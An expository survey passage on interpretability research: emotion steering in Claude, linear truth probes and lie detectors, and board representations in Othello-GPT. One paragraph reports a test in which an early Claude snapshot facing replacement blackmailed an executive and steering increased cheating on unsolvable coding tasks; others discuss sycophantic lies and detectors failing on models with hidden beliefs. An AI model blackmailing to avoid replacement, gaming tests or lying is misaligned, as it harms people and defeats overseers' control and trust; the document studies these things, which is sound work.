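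### Emotion directions and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged its activations and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. Those that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74).

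Next they added emotion vectors to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). However, the added vectors were large, at half the length of a typical activation.

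Similar edits changed more consequential behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no legitimate solution. The released model rarely uses blackmail in this test.

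Behaviour does not always change steadily with steering strength. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly uneven relationship between an emotion's strength and behaviour. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), refusal rates changed almost steadily with the strength of steering along arousal, the intensity of an emotion, but less consistently with valence. At the greatest strength, steering towards negative valence pushed 84% to 94% of outputs outside the range of normal responses. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. A large effect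 may therefore mean that the edit has broken the model, so results at modest strengths are better evidence.

### What an edit can establish

Editing a model's activations can show whether the model uses a piece of information or merely contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which researchers could decode a question's moral framing from a model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

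A successful edit can also mislead, because it can change the output through a direction the network doesn't use to carry sentiment. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks sentiment, but later layers ignore it and respond only to the second, which is zero for every real input. An unfavourable review gives (−1, 0) and a favourable one (1, 0). If we replace the unfavourable review's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the favourable one's, the activation becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is no longer zero. Replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0) and changes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found such dormant pathways in a real model. Editing one direction there reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output changed it by only 8%.

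DAS searches for whatever direction changes the answer, so it may have outperformed the simpler methods by finding the sentiment direction more precisely or by exploiting pathways that the model does not normally use. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that second possibility. They edited the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, where the illusion is less likely according to the 2023 paper. The comparison with whole activations is also reassuring. Ablating the direction at commas reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the commas' entire activations. In GPT-2 small, swapping the direction at the emotive words flipped 58% of answers, against 97% for swapping the entire activations there.

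I would therefore accept that these models use a sentiment direction, with some doubt about how much of their performance depends on it.

This still falls short of a goal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) similarly objects that these representations alter Claude's output without reorganising its attention or motivation the way emotions do in animals.

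Editing the direction also doesn't show what the model would use in new training, because an edit leaves the weights as they are and fine-tuning changes them. Suppose a developer rewards a model for recommending films with favourable reviews, and every favourable review in training contains the word "great". The model could learn to rely on the sentiment summary in its later layers or on that one word, and would get the same reward either way. The word also shifts the activation along the sentiment direction in early layers. Ablating the direction before training shows that the model's current judgements rely on it, but not which of these connections gradient descent would strengthen.

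Anthropic reports that Claude's emotion directions came from pretraining and that later training changed how they activate, making "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less so. Later training can therefore act on directions that already exist. But nobody designed that training to make a surface cue compete with the emotion concepts, so the result doesn't show which the model would have learned to use.

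## Directions for true and false statements

Truth is a harder test of linear representation than geography or sentiment. Favourable reviews share words such as "superb", and northern towns share associations with the north, so a crude average over words can partly capture sentiment and location. True sentences share no such words or associations. "The city of Paris is in France" and "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" differ in vocabulary, subject and form, and changing one word can make either false.

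A probe trained on true and false sentences could instead learn a property that usually accompanies truth. True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones, more people believe them, and listeners are more likely to approve of them. Determining which property the probe learned requires sentences that are true but lack the other property, or false but have it. Such sentences are easy to write for probability but harder to find for common belief, because whoever labels the sentences also relies largely on what people accept as true.

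### A method that uses no labels

People can't reliably label claims that they can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version is true. The versions also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and minimises the average of

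[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term enforces consistency by penalizing probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors confidence. The loss is 0 + 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 + 0.04 for 0.9 and 0.2.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate. They also tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on activations from the part of the network that processes the input stayed above 80%. But the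 model behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

The loss contains nothing specific to truth. Any property that holds for exactly one version of each question minimises it equally well. Farquhar and colleagues objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that such a method can find some other salient feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. If each prompt mentions which answer a character prefers, for example, a probe for "the character agrees" would score perfectly, because it would give one version a probability of 1 and the other 0. A probe for common belief would score almost as well, since people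 who believe a claim usually reject its negation.

Burns and colleagues' best reply is that their directions transfer across tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews, labelled "Positive" and "Negative", averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks. This rules out features tied to one dataset's answer words, but not a feature that tracks what people commonly believe, which would also transfer.

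### Separating truth from probability

Probes trained with labels also had problems. As Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recount in *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations, and it accurately classified statements as true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements, the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in its training data.

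Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets in which some of these features vary separately. The statements are about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Other datasets contain negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or". For statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave them. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned probability would therefore tend to mislabel negated statements.

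To test whether Llama-2 represents only how plausible a text is, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Llama-2 therefore encodes something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

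To locate where the model represents truth, they used pairs of statements that differ by one word. For example, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, but replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes it true. They copied activations from the true version into the false one, a single position and layer at a time, and measured how much the model's true-or-false answer changed. One influential group of activations was at the statement's last word and full stop, much as models represent sentiment at punctuation.

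When Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations with PCA, true and false statements separated clearly in the 13B and 70B models, but different datasets did not always separate along the same axis. In the 13B model, the true statements lay on one side for "larger than" and on the opposite side for "smaller than", while in the 70B model they lay on the same side for both. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China. Close association is correlated with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

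### The mass-mean probe and its edits

Marks and Tegmark's "mass-mean" probe takes the difference-of-means direction θ, which here points from false statements to true ones, and turns it into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

where x is an activation from which they have subtracted the overall average, and σ converts the score into a probability. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) instead. Here Σ records how activations vary within each class, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons.

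Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, adjusts the probe's direction to cancel the effect of unrelated features, which can make it a worse direction for edits. Suppose each activation has two numbers, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of (1, 1) to both. The difference of means is (2, 0), which represents only truth. The best classifier uses (1, −1) because this direction is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the unrelated feature doesn't affect the classifier's output. But (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding it to a false statement's activation changes the unrelated feature as well as truth.

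In the edits, the prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled true or false, then a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements, or the reverse.

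| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
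| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth directions were learned from statements about cities or numbers, yet they also changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish. In the 13B model, mass-mean directions had much larger effects than logistic regression directions, although both kinds of probe classified the statements about Spanish equally well, or nearly so. The last row weakens this result, because a direction for merely likely text also turned many verdicts from false to true, and likely and true nearly coincide in Spanish translations. The edits therefore show that the model uses these directions in its verdicts, but the edits separate truth from probability less well than the classification tests do.

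Classification did transfer widely. In the two larger models, every method trained on comparisons of numbers scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Negation and the second direction

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure under negation with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic i as

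a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μᵢ is the topic's average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements therefore points along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the product of the two:

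(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues measured how well a direction separates true statements from false ones by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfectly reversed order gives 0. The direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 on plain and negated statements together. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German statements, though its training data included neither. Their classifier, trained only on simple facts, was 94% accurate at detecting lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios.

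The share of truth-related variation that each direction explains changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured these shares in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 0.33, and in deeper layers t_G explained more than t_P. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, but generalised well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing.

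*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly proposes that transfer to negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection thus holds for a probe trained on plain statements in an early layer, but it doesn't rule out a more general direction in later layers.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conjecture that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In a corpus of news articles, false event mentions clustered slightly but clearly. The chance that two mentions from the same article were both definitely false was 0.09%, compared with the 0.044%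 expected if false mentions were scattered at random.

Their artificial data reduce this to four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and so judge whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves

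H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the last token. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A one-layer transformer can check whether an attribute is correct for its subject by cancelling vectors. The subject adds the vector for its correct attribute and subtracts its own vector. The attribute adds the vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own. These four terms at least partly cancel if the attribute is correct, but all four remain if it is wrong, which makes the activation longer. The network then divides each activation by its length. Activations for true sequences are shorter before this step, so the division enlarges whatever else they contain, which makes the next prediction more confident.

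The same division makes truth linearly readable. Before the division, true sequences cluster near the centre and false ones surround them, so no weighted sum can separate the two. After it, the components that all sequences share are larger in the true sequences, so a weighted sum can separate them from the false ones.

Learning happened in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and then confidently predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, at about the same time as the network became less confident in false sequences. Small transformers trained on English sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work, went through the same two phases. Because each network saw only one relation, these runs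 don't show that a single direction would work for several relations.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested two predictions in Llama-3-8B. When a statement about the language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable than when it followed two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. A pretrained model therefore seems to use such a direction to estimate how reliable the context is. It is less certain that the model acquired the direction in the same way as the small network, and Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several routes.

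In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies a subject. A network trained this way would therefore treat a falsehood as true if its training text repeated it often enough. The theory gives a reason to expect a direction for agreement with the training text, but no reason to expect that direction to mark common false beliefs as false.

### Rewording, harder tasks and lies

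If the direction tracks truth, it should still separate true from false statements when their wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in accuracy could not be due only to a probe fitted to other wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned to them. AUROC also fell on questions that the model answered correctly, and the larger Llama models may have been less robust. Some of the drop may come from the model failing to parse the altered sentence, since a typo can obscure a name the statement depends on.

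Transfer to new tasks is even less reliable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fail when the new domain is very different from the old one, and that combining several probes did not solve the problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on three other question sets. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter simple but increased the number of steps needed to check a statement.

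*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a description of ethical behaviour. It also includes two kinds of lie. In the first, sycophantic lying, a user who claims expertise suggests an answer to a science question, and the model abandons its earlier answer to agree. In the second, the prompt asks for statements by a dishonest person, so a true statement violates expectations and counts as the lie.

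| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step arithmetic | Simple facts, negated and joined facts | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | Three other question sets | 0.39–0.66 |
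| Ying and colleagues | Any one kind of truth or lie | The same kind | above 0.95 |
| Ying and colleagues | Any of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | about 0.55 |
| Ying and colleagues | Lies against expectation | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

The transfer from sums to cities is striking because "37 + 15 = 52" has almost nothing in common with a sentence about Paris. Transfer was weaker from counts over two cities to counts over five. A model can check a count over two cities by checking two facts, but with five it has to keep a running total. A linear probe trained on five cities classifies those statements fairly well, so the probe trained on two must have used a different direction. The direction also depends on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction found after the question "Is the following correct?" was almost perpendicular to the one found without it.

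Probes trained on TruthfulQA may transfer badly because its wrong answers are popular ones. A probe that partly tracked popularity would learn to label popular answers false, so it would tend to mislabel answers to ordinary questions, where the popular answer is usually right.

The lies that Ying and colleagues studied are more relevant to whether training could make a model pursue truth, because in these cases the truth conflicts with what the user wants or expects. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained 70B Llama, but only 0.62 in the version trained further as a chat assistant. The further training had moved the model's representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods, so a direction that exists after pretraining may not keep its meaning during fine-tuning.

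Probes also have trouble with role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that, across 31 models prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations performed much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

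### How many examples, and of what kinds

A truth probe for one kind of simple statement needs at most about a thousand labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 for city statements and 700 for arithmetic, and Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 for most kinds of truth. The experimenters chose these numbers, which are not minimums. Burns and colleagues varied the number and found that CCS sometimes worked well with a single unlabelled pair of answers, although results varied widely between datasets. For this test, they used the prompt on which the model was already most accurate, which made the task easier.

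More examples of the same kind would do little to improve transfer. Ten thousand plain statements about cities would fit "close association" as well as they fit truth. Adding negated statements separates the two. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets together raised scores on two of the question sets by 23 to 42 percentage points in three models trained to follow instructions, but the older GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points on average. Ying and colleagues also found a direction that worked for every kind of truth and lie they studied, once the probe had trained on all of them. Their result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it would detect a kind of lie missing from the training data.

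The general direction was also worse for steering. In Llama-8B, directions specific to one domain slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine specific directions into the general one, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Both effects were small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favoured directions learned from facts.

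The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how easily training could make a model's behaviour depend on truth. A few hundred may be enough to find a direction that separates true from false in familiar statements, but ruling out each rival property requires examples in which that property and truth differ. von Klinski and colleagues call for training data of this kind. Negated statements provide such examples for probability, but finding them for common belief requires someone to know which widely held beliefs are false.

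## Board positions inside transformers trained on game moves

Researchers who look for a truth direction can't always be sure which of their statements are true, and they can't check everything a language model read in training. Both problems go away if they train a transformer from scratch on only lists of moves from a board game. The moves and the rules determine what is on every square after each move, so a short program can produce the correct labels for a probe. The network never receives the rules or the board. If a probe can read the position from the trained network's activations far better than from an untrained network's, the trained network must have learned to compute the position from the moves.

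### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colour of a square depends on much more than who first played there. *MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of variants on the game, describes each variant by a starting board, an update rule U and a validation rule V:

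Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁), legal next moves = V(Bₖ)

Here mₖ is the k-th move and Bₖ is the board after it. The training data contain only the moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that start with discs on them. The tokens begin as random vectors, so the input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any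 game that opens with C4, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe mislabelled only 1.7% at the best layer, but on the random network it was hardly better than a linear one. They concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board nonlinearly.

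To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also use unedited information and partly restored the original disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.23 to 0.22.

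In another 1,000 cases, no legal sequence of moves could have produced the altered board, so the edit can't have worked by switching the network to some other game from its training data. The errors still fell from 1.76 to 0.18. When Li and colleagues based the edits on the linear probes instead, the predictions were worse than with no edit.

### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for black, white and empty were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty started at 91% and reached 99.6%.

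A disc in the corner square A1 shows why. It can never change colour, because no line has squares on both sides of a corner. If Black has just played there, White moves next, so the disc is "yours". After White plays somewhere else, it is Black's turn, so the same disc is "mine". Suppose the network stores ownership as a number m, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the player to move as a number s, +1 for Black and −1 for White. The table gives both numbers for a black disc in A1 and for a white one.

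| Disc in A1 | Player to move | m | s | Linear probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − c + b |
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + c + b |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − c + b |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + c + b |

A linear probe for colour computes am + cs + b, and a positive score means "black". The two scores for a black disc add up to 2b, as do the two scores for a white disc. Getting both black cases right requires b to be positive, and getting both white cases right requires b to be negative, so no choice of weights gets all four right. The colour is the product of m and s, which a weighted sum can't compute but a small nonlinear probe can. Linear colour probes still beat chance because telling empty squares from occupied ones doesn't depend on whose turn it is. The polarity-sensitive direction for truth has the same structure, since its sign depends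 on the product of a statement's truth and its polarity (whether it contains a negation).

Ownership is also more useful for predicting moves. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's, so the network can use the same weights for both. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network can separate the two sets of moves because the players alternate.

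The new directions also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for gradient-based edits with a nonlinear probe and 2.72 with no edit. The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for a flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board with that disc unflipped.

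The network must follow a whole game of captures to label a disc "black" or "mine", so neither label is a surface cue. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, yet a linear readout finds "mine" and misses "black". A concept may therefore be easy to read in the terms a network uses and hard to read in ours, regardless of how abstract it is. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, as a network might do to compute gravity. Whether that counts as a linear representation depends on whether we take distance or its square to be the natural quantity.

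The optimistic reply about goals therefore requires more than a pretrained model whose activations determine the developer's intended concept. The concept must also match a quantity the model encodes, or later training must teach the model to convert what it encodes into that concept.

A second example is the chess transformer described in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which receives only the moves of games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes can read the board from its activations. Adam Karvonen's 2024 paper on chess-playing language models also probes for the skill of the players. Unlike the board, skill can't be computed from the moves by a rule, so a network has to estimate it from how well someone plays. The estimate helps it predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones. The random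 games used to train Othello-GPT have no player skill to estimate. Skill is closer than board position to what a language model must infer about the author of a text.

### A board assembled from local rules

Decoding the board doesn't reveal how the network computes it. Othello-GPT can't start from the opening position and update it after every move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for successive steps.

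Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the Othello model applies many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One neuron they studied responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is correct if the move trapped discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on whose discs they were, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network must then correct it. Lin and colleagues also found neurons in the later layers that detect particular patterns of discs that make a move legal.

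*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the network such rules explain. It fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Replacing these neurons with the outputs of their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons lowered it sharply.

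In a finer test, Singh and colleagues chose one pattern that makes a given move legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. They compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the chosen pattern and 0.8% of the others. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But the move kept a good part of its probability in most positions, so the network must have other ways to identify it. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the local-rules description.

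Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer of the network than the correct board, even when only 90% of the squares had to be right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal board still worked at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside these simpler rules.

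The evidence for local rules is good, and it is compatible with the evidence that the network represents a board and uses it. But it affects how far we can trust the representation, because a collection of local rules can reproduce the update rule U in ordinary games and fail in rare ones. Any behaviour that later training attached to the board directions would then fail too. Li and colleagues' edits with unreachable boards don't show whether this happens, because they insert the altered disc directly, which skips the step from moves to board and tests only the step from board to legal moves.

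### Testing what fine-tuning picks up

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a network many times on small invented tasks and examine how it extrapolates from each, rather than probing or editing its activations. This is closer to goal learning than probing is, because giving a model a goal also takes new training. What the model learns then depends on which situations the retrained network treats as alike, and a probe can't determine that because the researcher chooses what it reads out. However, the invented tasks only attach labels to inputs, so they test concepts rather than goals.

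The simplest of their worlds is a lattice, a row of up to five positions. A marker starts at position 1, and the network sees only a list of steps, each "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. They did this with 100 separate sets of labels. A network that extrapolates by position should always give the same answer to two sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different answers to sequences that end in different places. This gives two measures:

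R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R, but its D is zero, so both are necessary. The choice between "black" and "mine" can't affect either measure, because they depend only on whether two states are identical. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that higher is better and, according to the caption of their results, 1 is perfect. (An appendix puts perfection at 0, but it too treats large values as the stronger bias towards the state.)

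The table compares networks that start from random weights with networks pretrained to predict moves. The LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2 is newer and also keeps a running summary of its input.

| Network | Pretrained | Lattice, R | Lattice, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
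| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining made every network treat sequences that end in the same place more consistently. Scores were high with two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. The transformer did worst throughout, even though every pretrained network predicted legal steps perfectly. For Othello, they used openings that play the same squares in different orders, so a network couldn't succeed by checking only which squares had discs on them. Pretraining did not improve the transformer's R, and it lowered D from 0.84 to 0.62, which means the pretrained transformer was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards.

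The transformer disproportionately confused boards with the same legal next moves. Its D was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allow the same moves, and 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves. All five kinds of network showed a gap in this direction. In *MetaOthello*'s notation, the bias was towards V(B), the set of legal moves, rather than the board B itself. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often still allowed the right moves.

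This result makes sense given how the network is pretrained. It learns to predict the next move, and the best prediction is the same for two boards with the same legal moves. Other differences between the boards will affect later legal moves, but a transformer can compute those differences when they matter, because it can look back at the full list of moves each time.

This is harder to reconcile with probes that read the board almost perfectly. One difference is that Nanda and colleagues' probes took around 100,000 training samples to converge, whereas Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on 100. A network can encode the board linearly even if a small amount of new training picks up something else first. With 500 examples, the pretrained transformer's D rose to 0.85 but its R fell to 0.58, so it told more boards apart and treated identical ones less consistently. Per-square accuracy also overstates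 how well a probe reads the whole board. A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly gets all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors are independent.

Random labels are also an unusually hard test, because no weighted sum over the squares predicts them. But a goal in Othello, such as holding more discs than the opponent, would be a simple function of the board. Vafa and colleagues tested three such functions in a separate experiment, and pretraining clearly helped with those.

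| Task | Transformer, not pretrained | Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Does Black or White have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Are more of Black's discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

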